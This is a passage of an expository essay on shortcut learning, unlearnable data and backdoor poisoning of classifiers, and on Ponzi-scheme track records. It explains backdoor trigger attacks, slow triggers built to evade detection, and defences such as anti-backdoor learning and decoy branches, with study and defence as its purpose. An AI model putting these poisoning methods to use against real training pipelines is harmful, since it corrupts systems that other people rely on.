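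This counts against the linear version of the explanation more than against shortcuts in general. Liu and colleagues trained a network on pictures with autoregressive noise, then added the noise to unrelated pictures. The network gave the noise's label 99.5 per cent of the time, so the noise is an easy feature for a deep convolutional network, though not for a linear model. An adversary needs a feature that is easy for the particular learner. But the same test gave only 18 per cent for REM, another effective method, so there the network can't simply be predicting the label from the alteration. Zhu and colleagues propose that every effective method reduces the mutual information between the features a network computes from a clean picture and from its altered version. Across ten methods, this reduction correlated fairly well with the loss of accuracy (0.78). It seems closer to a measure of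 the damage than to an explanation of it, though they used it to design a stronger attack.

Planted shortcuts are no longer confined to photographs. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists versions for text, aimed at language models used for classification, and for three-dimensional scans. But Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that pictures made unlearnable for classification remain useful for training networks on other tasks, such as dividing a scene into regions. A planted feature is a shortcut to particular labels, so an adversary who doesn't know which labels the learner will use can't reliably plant one. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that existing unlearnable data also lose their effect on networks already trained on other pictures, presumably because those networks start with useful features and don't need to find any. It proposes a method that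 restores the effect.

### Training models that have to differ

The most direct way to weaken the bias is to change the network itself, for instance its activation function. Most proposals for addressing shortcuts instead keep the network and train several copies, with a rule that keeps them from all relying on the same feature. Shah and colleagues found that an ensemble of networks trained independently, without such a rule, still relied on the simplest feature because every member had the same bias.

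In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train many small classifiers side by side on the same data and penalize them for relying on the same features. For each classifier and each training example, they compute the input gradient, which measures how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and so indicates which parts the classifier is using. Every classifier has to fit the labels, and the penalty grows when two classifiers have gradients that point the same way. Since some classifiers soon use the simplest feature, others have to use more complex ones to lower the penalty.

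They tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. In training, each of the four predicted the label perfectly. At test time, they randomised three of the pictures and measured accuracy on the fourth. They trained 32 ordinary networks with various standard regularisers, and repeated this five times. Every network used the handwritten digit and scored no better than chance on the other three pictures. With the diversity penalty, some classifiers in the collection learned patterns that the ordinary networks missed.

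Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use unlabelled examples from the setting where the learner will work. Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. Train one network with several output heads. Each head must fit the labelled training data, but on the unlabelled examples the heads' predictions must be as close to statistically independent as possible.
2. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, ask for the correct labels of a few, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

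Suppose that the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The correct label for a single picture of a cow in the desert then shows which head to keep. The first stage trains the heads to be independent, not just to disagree, because a head could disagree with another on every picture by using the same feature and giving the opposite answer.

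Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on tasks where the shortcut was right on every training example. With 4 labels from the new setting, it outperformed two methods that retrained the network on 128 labels. On the task of telling water birds from land birds, where the shortcut is usually but not always right, DivDis raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by more than 15 per cent.

### Choosing among the models

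A learner that has several models still doesn't know which is right, and it can't find out by testing them on held-out examples from the same source. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the learner must use outside information to select a model, and Lee and colleagues' method includes a stage that asks for labels. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on other data, adds that complex features are not inherently better. A learner that always picked the most complicated model to avoid planted shortcuts would make different mistakes.

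The methods do reduce how much outside information the learner needs. The invented shortcut from the previous section was 950 bits shorter than the true rule and right on every training example. Suppose the learner now gets some trusted examples on which the shortcut fails. If each error adds about 6.6 bits, as in the spam example, a learner using a two-part code needs 144 of these examples before it switches to the true rule. A learner that already holds both rules as separate heads, and chooses between them only by their accuracy on trusted examples, needs one. In effect, it ignores the shortcut's 950-bit advantage, which is reasonably safe because, with only two candidates, the wrong one is unlikely to pass by luck.

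This only works if the true rule is among the candidates. *Agree to Disagree* says its method looks for the best hypothesis among the few simplest. An adversary could plant several different shortcuts so that the few simplest hypotheses don't include the true rule. *Agree to Disagree* also warns that when a method uses examples from outside the training set, the models will learn to tell the two sets apart if that is easier than learning diverse features. They can then agree on anything that looks like training data and differ on the rest while all relying on the same shortcut. Unlearnable data might well cause this, since the training pictures carry the alteration and clean pictures don't.

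Diversity methods are therefore most useful to a learner that can get only a few labels the adversary didn't influence. A learner with no such labels would know that it faces a choice, which may be enough reason to delay acting, but it couldn't make the choice.

### Blunting the attack without changing the preference

The other reply to the case for weakening is that a learner can keep its preference and remove the planted feature. Unlearnable data suit this approach because the alterations must be too faint for people to notice, usually no more than 8 steps out of 255 in any colour value.

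**Early stopping** means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out data during training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, with one of the strongest alterations they compared, the network reached 57 per cent accuracy by epoch 8 but ended at 8 per cent. Stopping at epoch 8 recovers much of the lost accuracy, but still falls far short of the roughly 94 per cent that clean data give. Early stopping helps much less against alterations that the network learns immediately, such as the coloured squares. The held-out pictures must also be clean. If they come from the same altered collection, the shortcut works on them too, and accuracy will appear to keep improving.

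At every step, adversarial training changes each training picture in the way that most increases the network's error, within a fixed limit, and then trains on the result. If the limit is as large as the planted alteration, the network can't rely on the alteration, because the training procedure can cancel it. JPEG compression takes much less computation. It discards fine detail that people barely see, and most planted alterations consist of such detail. Even simpler processing defeats some alterations. Liu and colleagues found that converting pictures to shades of grey raised accuracy from 25 to 89 per cent against error-minimising noise, one of the oldest methods.

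Zhu and colleagues measured both defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The figures are percentages of clean test pictures that the network classified correctly:

| Training data | No defence | Adversarial training, budget 4/255 | Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | JPEG at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5 | 89.8 | 85.1 | 83.1 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
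| Autoregressive noise | 17.4 | 89.8 | 84.5 | 82.8 |
| REM (designed to resist adversarial training) | 22.9 | 39.5 | 86.0 | 82.2 |
| MI-UE (Zhu and colleagues' own attack) | 10.0 | 31.8 | 70.6 | 81.9 |

With the larger budget or heavy compression, the network does nearly as well on most of the altered data as it does on clean data with the same treatment. But the treatment lowers accuracy on clean data by 9 to 11 points, and a learner that doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with its data has to accept that loss every time. Lighter compression reduces the loss but also gives less protection. At quality 50, Liu and colleagues got 88 per cent on clean data but only 51 per cent against their own alterations and 35 per cent against Yu and colleagues' synthetic ones.

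People who make unlearnable data have also adapted to these defences. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports alterations that hold adversarially trained networks to 74.5 per cent accuracy, which is 21.5 per cent below the result of training on the original pictures. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) found that moderate JPEG compression raised accuracy on several kinds of unlearnable data by 38 per cent on average. Its own method simulates JPEG while designing the alterations, which lowered accuracy under compression from 63 to 39 per cent. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the alteration over coarse and fine detail so that no single filter removes it, and reports accuracy often close to guessing under data augmentation, adversarial training and several defences built specifically for unlearnable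 data. Zhu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that getting past the best defences remained a challenge, but by the summer this was less clear.

When these defences succeed, it is because the planted feature is faint. Someone who wants to share holiday photographs has to keep the feature faint, but other adversaries may not have to. Shah and colleagues tried adversarial training on datasets whose simple feature was as prominent as the complex ones, and the networks still ignored every complex feature.

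## The case for keeping the preference or making it stricter

A backdoor is an extra rule on top of the true one, so an adversary can't plant it in a learner that has no capacity for extra rules. Weakening the preference for simplicity adds capacity. On this view, the preference should instead be tightened until the learner can only just fit the true rule. The argument doesn't cover unlearnable data, where the false rule is simpler than the true one.

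For the spam filter with the 1,000-bit true rule and the 60-bit trigger clause, counting every bit of the hypothesis twice barely hinders the adversary, who then needs 19 poisoned messages instead of ten. A hard limit on length is much more effective, because a learner that rules out every hypothesis longer than 1,050 bits can't add the clause to the complete true rule, no matter how many poisoned messages the adversary sends.

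### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum prove a theorem based on this idea of room. In their model, a learner sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam. It chooses from a fixed class H of hypotheses that contains the true rule h*, and outputs any member of H that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Manoj (2025) devotes a chapter of *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* to the same model.

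A patch function represents the trigger. It takes an input and returns a marked version of it. The mark may be conspicuous, but it must not change the correct answer, so a spam message with the mark is still spam:

$$h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$$

The adversary knows the true rule and the source of the clean data. It attacks as follows:

1. It chooses a target label (here "not spam"), a patch function and a number m.
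2. It draws m random messages that are really spam, applies the patch to each, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training set.
3. It succeeds if some hypothesis in H fits all the clean and poisoned examples and the learner's chosen hypothesis then gives the target label to at least a share 1 − ε of newly patched spam. This must happen with probability at least 1 − δ, however many clean examples the learner has.

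With enough clean data, the learner's hypothesis will also be accurate on ordinary mail, so its owner will see nothing wrong.

Memorization capacity measures how much room H has for this. Take k non-overlapping sets of inputs, each with probability zero under the clean data. Manoj and Blum call these irrelevant sets. There are 2^k ways to give each set a label. If, for every such labeling, H contains a hypothesis that matches it and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1, then the learner can memorize all k sets on top of the true rule. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which this is possible, and it never exceeds the VC dimension. For a backdoor, the sets that matter are those a patch function can produce, such as "all spam with the mark".

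If the capacity for such sets is at least one, a backdoor attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where d is the VC dimension. Ignoring constants, an adversary who wants 90 per cent success with 99 per cent certainty against a class with d = 10 needs about 150. A capacity of k lets the adversary plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

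If the capacity is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed. Suppose one did. Patched spam could not make up a noticeable share of ordinary mail, because a filter that let it through would then make noticeable errors on ordinary mail and reveal the attack. Patched spam would therefore be an irrelevant set. But the backdoored hypothesis and h* label this set differently while agreeing on ordinary mail, so the learner can memorize the set, and the capacity is at least one, not zero.

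One of Manoj and Blum's examples shows the link to simplicity. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches s times along the line, dividing it into bands. The learner allows every rule with at most d switches. Flipping the label at a single point inside a band takes two extra switches, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. If the true rule has three switches and the learner allows nine, it can fit three false exceptions. If the learner allows only three, it can't flip any point inside a band without getting ordinary inputs wrong.

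The theorem also shows that keeping the preference isn't enough to resist the attack. It applies to any learner that fits all its training data, including one that always picks the simplest fitting hypothesis. Given enough poisoned examples, every hypothesis in the class that fits them is very likely to follow the trigger. To resist, the learner has to exclude the backdoored hypotheses or accept some errors on the training data in exchange for a simpler rule.

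### A trigger in an empty dimension

Linear classifiers illustrate how data can leave a learner with unwanted freedom in choosing a classifier. In an invented example, a spam filter describes each message by three numbers and lets the message through if their weighted sum is positive. The first number, x₁, lies between 1 and 5 for wanted mail and between −5 and −1 for spam. The second is irrelevant to the label. The third counts an obscure character and is zero in all ordinary mail. The data therefore vary in only two of the three dimensions, and the true rule is x₁ > 0.

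The adversary's trigger is one copy of the obscure character, which sets x₃ to 1. Now consider the rule

$$x_1 + 10x_3 > 0$$

On ordinary mail x₃ is zero, so this rule gives the same answers as the true one. On marked spam the sum is at least −5 + 10 = 5, so the message gets through. A linear classifier can represent either rule because it has a weight for x₃, which isn't needed to classify ordinary mail.

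Manoj and Blum prove that linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s when the data occupy s of d dimensions and the adversary can add any fixed shift to an input. Each unused dimension can hold a trigger. They also give a case in which the capacity is zero. The data fill a solid convex region, and every small ball inside it has a nonzero probability of containing an ordinary input, so tilting the flat boundary even slightly misclassifies some ordinary inputs.

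Photographs are much closer to the first case, since nearly all arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph. Deleting the dimensions that are unused in the training data won't remove x₃ once the adversary has sent messages that use it. To remove x₃, the learner would have to delete features that appear in only a few messages, and some of those features will be genuine.

### A limit on the size of the weights

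The backdoored rule needs a large weight on x₃, which suggests limiting the size of the weights instead of the number of dimensions. Manoj and Blum prove that this can expose the attack. Let γ be the margin of the clean data, the largest distance a flat boundary can keep from the nearest clean example on either side. In the spam example, γ is 1. The learner must make the weighted sum at least 1 for wanted mail and at most −1 for spam. The smallest weights that do this on the clean data have length 1/γ, and the learner allows nothing longer. Assume also that the trigger moves an input by at most γ.

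Now suppose that the learner nevertheless finds weights w that fit everything. If there are enough clean and poisoned examples, these weights must also work on most new messages, both unmarked and marked. So there is at least one spam message x that they classify as spam without the mark η and as wanted mail with it, each time with the required margin:

$$w \cdot x \le -1, \qquad w \cdot (x+\eta) \ge 1$$

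Subtracting gives w · η ≥ 2. Since w · η can't exceed the length of w times the length of η,

$$\|w\| \ge \frac{2}{\|\eta\|} \ge \frac{2}{\gamma}$$

This is twice the permitted length, so no permitted weights can fit the poisoned training set with the required margin. In the spam example, the shortest weights that fit it with that margin are (1, 0, 6), which have a length of about 6.1, and the limit is 1. If the learner was supposed to fit its data perfectly, this failure shows that something is wrong with the data.

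The learner cannot tell which messages are at fault, though, and the result needs quite favourable conditions. The learner has to set the limit using the margin of the clean data, but it sees only the mixture. The proof leaves some slack, since any limit below 2/γ gives the same contradiction. There is less slack in the trigger's size. If the learner allows weights of length 1.1 and the adversary puts 14 copies of the character in each message instead of one, the weights (1, 0, 0.43) fit both rules. And if a few honest senders have mislabelled their mail, the learner won't find a perfect fit even without an adversary.

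Manoj and Blum have a related result for learners that know which triggers are possible. Such a learner can use adversarial training, which counts an example as correct only if no possible trigger changes the answer. With enough poisoned examples, no rule can meet this standard on all the data, because the poisoned examples label marked spam as wanted mail, while resisting the trigger on clean examples means labeling it as spam. The learner therefore either ends up with a rule that resists every possible trigger or finds that its errors stay high and rejects the data. In a trial on handwritten digits, errors rose with the share of poisoned examples. They also prove that learning a rule that resists all the triggers is nearly equivalent, in the amount of data needed, to finding and deleting enough of the poisoned examples.

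Limiting the complexity of ordinary classifiers can also make backdoors ineffective. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) raised the weight β of the poisoned examples in training from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted like any others). In a two-dimensional illustration, a classifier with a strong penalty on complexity fitted the poisoned examples only when β was close to 1, whereas one with a penalty a tenth as large fitted them at a low β. Across their experiments on pictures, they found a range of settings in which classifiers were accurate on clean pictures and backdoors were ineffective. They explain this by the large increase in complexity that a backdoor requires. However, many of their classifiers used fixed features, and networks that learn their own features may respond differently.

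### Networks learn triggers first

Another argument for keeping the preference is that defenders can use it to find the examples that carry the trigger, even when the network has enough capacity to learn the trigger and does so. The link between trigger and label is so simple that a network should learn it early.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested this with nine attacks, each altering 10 per cent of CIFAR-10. In every case, the training loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones, and in six of the nine it was almost zero after two epochs. Stronger attacks produced faster drops. Li and colleagues argue that an adversary can't easily avoid this fast drop, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or needs many more poisoned examples.

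Simply deleting the pictures that the network fits first doesn't work well. Some poisoned pictures have a high loss and escape deletion, and a few of the attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 of them. If the learner waits longer to be sure, the network also fits many clean pictures, and the two groups overlap. Li and colleagues' method therefore has two stages:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, training holds each picture's loss near 0.5, which means giving the picture's label a probability of about 0.61. Whenever a picture's loss drops below this level, training pushes it back up. Clean pictures stay near the level, but the network learns poisoned ones so readily that many fall through it. The learner then sets aside the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss.
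2. For the remaining epochs, training lowers the loss on the other 99 per cent and raises it on the pictures set aside.

The second stage works even though most of the poisoned pictures are still in the 99 per cent, because all the poisoned pictures rely on the same link between the trigger and one label. Breaking that link in a few pictures weakens it in the rest.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average success rate from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent and slightly raised average accuracy on clean pictures. It did worst against an attack that combines features of ordinary pictures, which still succeeded 30 per cent of the time. Against BadNets, whose trigger is a fixed patch, it held the success rate to about 5 per cent even when 70 per cent of the training pictures carried the trigger.

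Later tests were less favourable. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested anti-backdoor learning with a larger network and found that attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 28 per cent of the time on average, and one succeeded 94 per cent of the time. On German traffic signs, the average was 52 per cent. On clean CIFAR-10, where all the pictures that the method sets aside and unlearns are genuine, it lowered accuracy from 91 to 70 per cent, although Li and colleagues had reported a loss of less than one point with the same type of network.

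### A decoy for the trigger

In August 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues published a defence that works without sorting the pictures. It gives the network a second, much shallower branch that runs directly from the picture to the final classifier, trains both branches together, and discards the shallow one afterwards. The shallow branch is too small to learn much about cats and lorries, but it can learn a trigger quickly. Once it has, the poisoned pictures produce little error, so there is little gradient left to train the main branch on the trigger, an effect known as gradient starvation.

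The researchers checked that the decoy doesn't start with an advantage. With random weights, the two branches received error signals of nearly equal size. Within six epochs, the decoy's signal on poisoned pictures was more than 20 times as large as the main branch's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as large for some attacks that keep the correct labels. On clean pictures, the ratio stayed near one.

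Without further measures, the main branch still learns the trigger eventually, so the method has to keep the branches distinct. For each picture, it combines their answers and gives more weight to the less certain branch, so the main branch can still learn ordinary pictures that the decoy has picked up. Four additional terms in the training objective keep the main branch from learning poisoned pictures in the same way. They make the branches compute different features, give different answers, and avoid what the other branch had learned by the previous epoch, while the decoy continues in the direction it has already taken. When the researchers removed any one of these terms, at least three of the five attacks they tested succeeded.

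With the complete method, the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.5 to 0.4 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by only about one point, to 93.4 per cent. In a separate comparison, the defence increased training time by about 27 per cent. When nobody had tampered with the data, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. These results are much better than those of anti-backdoor learning in the same tests.

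However, a trigger can still do harm when the attack success rate is low, because the rate counts only inputs that receive the adversary's chosen label. In one case that Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe, the main branch was almost certain that a poisoned picture belonged to a class that was neither correct nor the adversary's choice. This might be good enough for an adversary who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised.

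The decoy also has to be the right size. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for decoys with one, two and three blocks of layers:

| Attack | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a fixed patch) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the picture) | 81.7 | 1.3 | 80.4 |
| Dynamic (a trigger that differs between pictures) | 86.3 | 1.1 | 65.2 |

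A decoy that is too small can't learn the more complicated triggers, while one that is too large becomes so confident in its answers that the weighting sends the poisoned pictures to the main branch. Zhu, Wang and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size from the design of the main network, and it works well across several networks and datasets. For new attacks, they suggest starting from this size and adjusting it. But a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack can't measure its success rate, so it is unclear what would guide the adjustment.

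The defence works only if the trigger is simple compared with everything else in the pictures and simple enough for the decoy. This assumption is narrower than "backdoors are simple", and an adversary can try to violate it.

### Rare cases and natural triggers

A more basic problem with the argument from limited room is that a useful model needs room for rare true cases, and an adversary can take that room. Suppose the spam filter's 1,000-bit true rule includes a 60-bit clause for genuine but odd-looking notices from a small bank, and the training set contains five of them. The learner has a hard limit of 1,000 bits, so it can't add the trigger clause, but it can replace the bank's clause with it. At about 6.6 bits for each unexplained message, this saves 66 bits on the ten poisoned messages and adds 33 on the bank's notices. A learner that selects the best fit within its limit will make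 the exchange.

This is consistent with Manoj and Blum's theorem, which says that if the capacity is zero, planting a backdoor must reduce accuracy on clean data. Here accuracy falls only for one small bank's customers, and the filter's owner could easily miss it. Manoj and Blum also define capacity relative to the true rule and the clean data, so a learner would have to know almost everything it was meant to learn before it could allow exactly the right capacity.

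Khaddaj and colleagues point to evidence that this difficulty arises in practice. Some defences guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed, for instance by training separate models on different parts of the data. They work only if a model can be accurate using only features supported by many examples. In real datasets, many important features are supported by only a few, so a defence that stays accurate can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisoned examples.

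The hats and tennis balls are also a problem for the argument from speed, because a defence that removes whatever the network learns fastest does so whether or not an adversary put it there.

A defender has to assume something, so Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on new examples with the feature improves when the training set contains k + 1 examples with it instead of k. By this measure, a rare dog breed is a strong feature, while grass is a weak one. If some natural feature with as many examples were stronger than the trigger, an adversary could use it as a better trigger without altering anything. A defender would then have no reason to single out the planted trigger.

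To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the data, and recorded how each picture's presence affected the answers on the others. They then removed the most suspicious 10 per cent of pictures (20 per cent in one case) and retrained. Accuracy on pictures carrying the trigger rose from between 11 and 76 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In one case the assumption failed at first because there were too many poisoned pictures. Half of them were enough to plant the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30 per cent of the data instead of 50 solved this.

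The results support the assumption for these eight attacks. But the method, like anti-backdoor learning, identifies strong features whether or not they are false. According to its own justification, some natural features might serve an adversary equally well, and deleting those from the training set would often make the model worse.

### Triggers that the network learns slowly

An adversary who knows that a defence looks for quickly learned examples can try to slow the learning down. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes attacks that spread fragments of the trigger over many training examples and show the complete trigger only when the model is in use.

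Defences based on learning speed have held up well in the tests their designers ran. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), which separates pictures by how much their loss falls during training, tested its defence against a trigger designed to make the loss fall by similar amounts for clean and poisoned pictures. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 99.8 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried three attacks on their own method. One slowed the learning of poisoned pictures, another stopped a decoy from learning them, and the third made their features resemble those of clean pictures. None succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time against the defence.

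The explanation in both papers is that the adversary had to design the trigger on its own copy of the network. The trigger was hard for that copy to learn, but not for a network that the defender trained from scratch. This is encouraging for defenders who control training, but it shows only that those triggers transferred poorly, not that every effective trigger must be quick to learn. The WaNet and Dynamic results suggest otherwise, since neither attack was designed with the decoy in mind and both defeated the decoy when it was one block too small or too large.

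Li and colleagues reply that slow triggers need more poisoned examples, which is probably right in most cases. That may be enough to stop an adversary who can add only a few dozen examples, but it won't stop one who controls a large part of the data. Any efficient defence also has limits, since *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) uses a cryptographic method of disguising programs to show that, for some very general classes of functions, no efficient procedure can reliably detect a backdoor.

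## The case for keeping the preference and judging more evidence

A third answer is for the learner to keep its preference for simple hypotheses but apply it to more evidence than the adversary's data. The previous two answers concern only how strongly the learner should prefer simple explanations of that data. The observer across the street knows more than the twelve-evening record shows, for instance that the lamp's owner has heard about the bet. ALTERNATE is the simplest account of the record, but it may not be the simplest account once the owner and the bet are included.

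The main example is a **Ponzi scheme**, a fraud in which the operator claims to invest people's money but pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits. Anyone who withdraws gets the promised profit until withdrawals exceed new deposits. Then everyone still in the scheme loses their money.

### The simplest reading of a selected record

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) presents the argument as a dialogue. A Spokesperson for "Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated" points out that everyone who invested with a certain Bernie Bankman got back 144 per cent of their money two years later. The Spokesperson says the empirical prediction is more of the same, and that doubting it requires elaborate theories about motives and accounts that nobody has observed. An Epistemologist answers that observations alone never yield a prediction. Bankman may invest well and multiply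 the money by 1.2 each year, or he may pay early investors out of later deposits. Both theories fit the record, and nobody has observed either his honesty or his dishonesty.

The Epistemologist concedes that someone with no other data and no other model of the world should expect 1.44 again. Physicists reason this way about the mass of the electron, which has measured the same for a century. But an electron has no known parts that could be carrying out a deception, and no other evidence bears on the question. A fund consists of people and trades, and people know a lot about both, including how hard it is to earn 20 per cent every year. The record itself is also selective, because it covers only the investors who withdrew their money.

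Yudkowsky's standard is that the whole model of the world should be simple and fit the data, which is the two-part code applied to everything the learner has seen. A description of the Ponzi hypothesis from scratch is very long, because it has to cover money, greed and lying. A learner that already knows about these only has to specify that this fund is a Ponzi scheme, which takes about 10 bits if one fund in 1,000 is (an invented figure). If one fund in 10,000 can reliably earn 20 per cent a year, specifying that this fund can takes about 13 bits, so fraud is now the shorter hypothesis.

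These bits measure how common each kind of fund is, not how long a program for it would be. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he warns that nobody can decide whether to trust the company by counting the bytes of a program. The position is therefore less distinctive than it first appears, because the learner relies mostly on knowledge of funds and fraudsters. The simplicity preference only adds the requirement that every exception to the learner's general picture be supported by enough evidence.

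### How little a good record shows

Suppose that a manager with no skill makes only fair bets, starts with 1 and can't go below zero. The average final sum is then 1. If the manager reaches 1.44 or more with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least 1.44p to the average, so

$$1.44\,p \le 1, \qquad p \le \frac{1}{1.44} \approx 0.69$$

This is a case of Markov's inequality. One bet that pays 44 per cent with probability 0.69 and otherwise loses everything reaches the limit. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that a manager can also get there in steady steps. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the factors by which the fund is supposed to beat a benchmark each year, none of them below 1. A manager with no ability can produce exactly that series with probability

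$$\frac{1}{x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_T}$$

Two years at 1.2 again give 1/1.44.

The manager does this by selling options, contracts that pay the buyer if some event happens. In an example from *Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young 2007), a manager named Oz raises $100 million and sells 111 options, each of which pays $1 million if a hurricane hits Florida. Any event with a 10 per cent chance would do. At a fair price the options bring in about $11 million, and Oz puts everything into Treasury bills (short-term US government debt) at 4 per cent. Nine times in ten he owes nothing, and the fund ends the year at about $115.5 million. Otherwise he pays out $111 million, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz has a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years without a crash, and with the usual fees he can expect to earn more than $19 million in that time.

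A skilled manager produces the 144 per cent record with probability at most 1, and a determined imitator can produce it with probability 0.69. The record therefore favours skill over imitation by a factor of at most 1/0.69, or 1.44. Interest lowers this factor, because the imitator has to fake only the return above the benchmark. If Treasury bills pay 4 per cent, the imitator succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the factor falls to 1.33.

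More frequent reports don't help. A manager who reports every day has to fake a much smaller gain each time, and Foster and Young show that the chance of faking the whole series stays the same. Only the total gain counts, so large gains over many years are harder to fake. They give these chances, in per cent, that an imitator survives:

| Yearly return above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
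|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86 | 74 | 55 |
| 10% | 62 | 39 | 15 |
| 20% | 40 | 16 | 3 |

In *A Markov Test for Alpha*, Foster, Stine and Young (2011) turn the inequality into a statistical test. An investor can reject "no skill" at the usual 5 per cent level only if the fund has grown twenty-fold after subtracting the safe interest rate and correcting for market movements. At 20 per cent a year that takes more than 16 years, and at 3 per cent about a century. They also constructed a fund that holds the stock market index and adds 2 per cent every six months through a bet that has about a 2 per cent chance of bankrupting it. On its record of less than 25 years, a standard test rejected "no skill" with a p-value below 0.00001. Their own test gave a p-value of 0.14, which isn't significant.

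Investors can also mislead themselves by looking only at winners. Foster and colleagues tested Berkshire Hathaway, a company famous for its returns, and got a p-value of about 0.00095 with a more powerful version of their test. If Berkshire is the best of 500 stocks, the p-value corrected for that selection is 0.475.

All of this assumes that the returns are real. A Ponzi operator makes them up, so he can almost certainly produce the same record until the money runs out. The record then favours skill over fraud by a factor of about 1, which is almost no evidence either way. A longer record helps a little, because such schemes tend to collapse. If a tenth of the surviving schemes collapsed each year, a ten-year record would favour skill by a factor of about 2.9.

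### Letting the prior odds decide

Since the record barely distinguishes the hypotheses, the answer depends on how common each kind of fund was to begin with. Take 100,000 funds, with invented numbers of each kind, and ignore interest:

| Kind of fund | Number | Chance of the 144% record | Number with the record | Share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10 | 100% | 10 | 4% |
| Unskilled, betting as Oz does | 200 | 69% | 139 | 56% |
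| Ponzi scheme | 100 | 100% | 100 | 40% |
| All others | 99,690 | about 0 | 0 | 0% |

An investor who sees the record should think it 96 per cent likely that the manager has no skill, but the record may well continue anyway. If a Ponzi scheme has a 60 per cent chance of lasting another two years, the next investor has a 67 per cent chance of getting back 144 per cent of their money. The Spokesperson's prediction is probably right, but the investment still loses about 4 per cent on average, assuming that investors recover nothing after a failure. A guarantee that the learner will make few mistakes therefore does not protect an investor who can lose everything through one mistake.

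Now suppose the investor asks a bank the manager doesn't control to confirm the fund's trades and holdings. Say a skilled fund passes this check 95 per cent of the time, and an imitator or a Ponzi scheme passes 5 per cent of the time. Each independent pass multiplies the odds of skill by 19, so the first raises the chance of skill from 4 to 44 per cent and the second raises it to 94. To get the same factor from the fund's record, the investor would have to see 20 per cent returns for 16 years, and that would be evidence only against the imitators, not the Ponzi schemes.

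### Paying only for results

An investor might hope to avoid judging managers at all by designing fees that only a skilled manager would accept. Foster and Young show why this is hard. Let X be the total growth that a skilled manager can deliver with certainty (1.44 here) and φ the fee for delivering it. The manager also puts up a deposit δ and forfeits it if the fund fails. A skilled manager could have invested that deposit and gained δ(X − 1), so the job is worth taking only if

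$$\varphi > \delta\,(X-1)$$

An imitator earns the fee with probability 1/X and otherwise loses the deposit. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the job is worth taking if

$$\frac{\varphi}{X} > \delta\left(1-\frac{1}{X}\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by X gives the first condition again. So any deposit large enough to keep out the imitators also keeps out the skilled managers.

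*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using only their returns histories. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses won't stop the gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. In a 2008 version of *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young infer that skilled managers will have to distinguish themselves by something other than their track records.

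Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, propose a scheme that avoids the result. It pools the managers' deposits and redistributes them according to performance, so that weaker managers compensate better ones for the money they tie up. Only the best managers then agree to take part, provided that nobody can more than double the money in one period. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that if someone can, no contract based on returns alone can separate certain pairs of managers. They say the scheme shows what could be done, not what should be done. It also relies on the investor seeing the true returns, so a Ponzi operator could win the competition by inventing higher ones.

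### What Madoff's returns could not show

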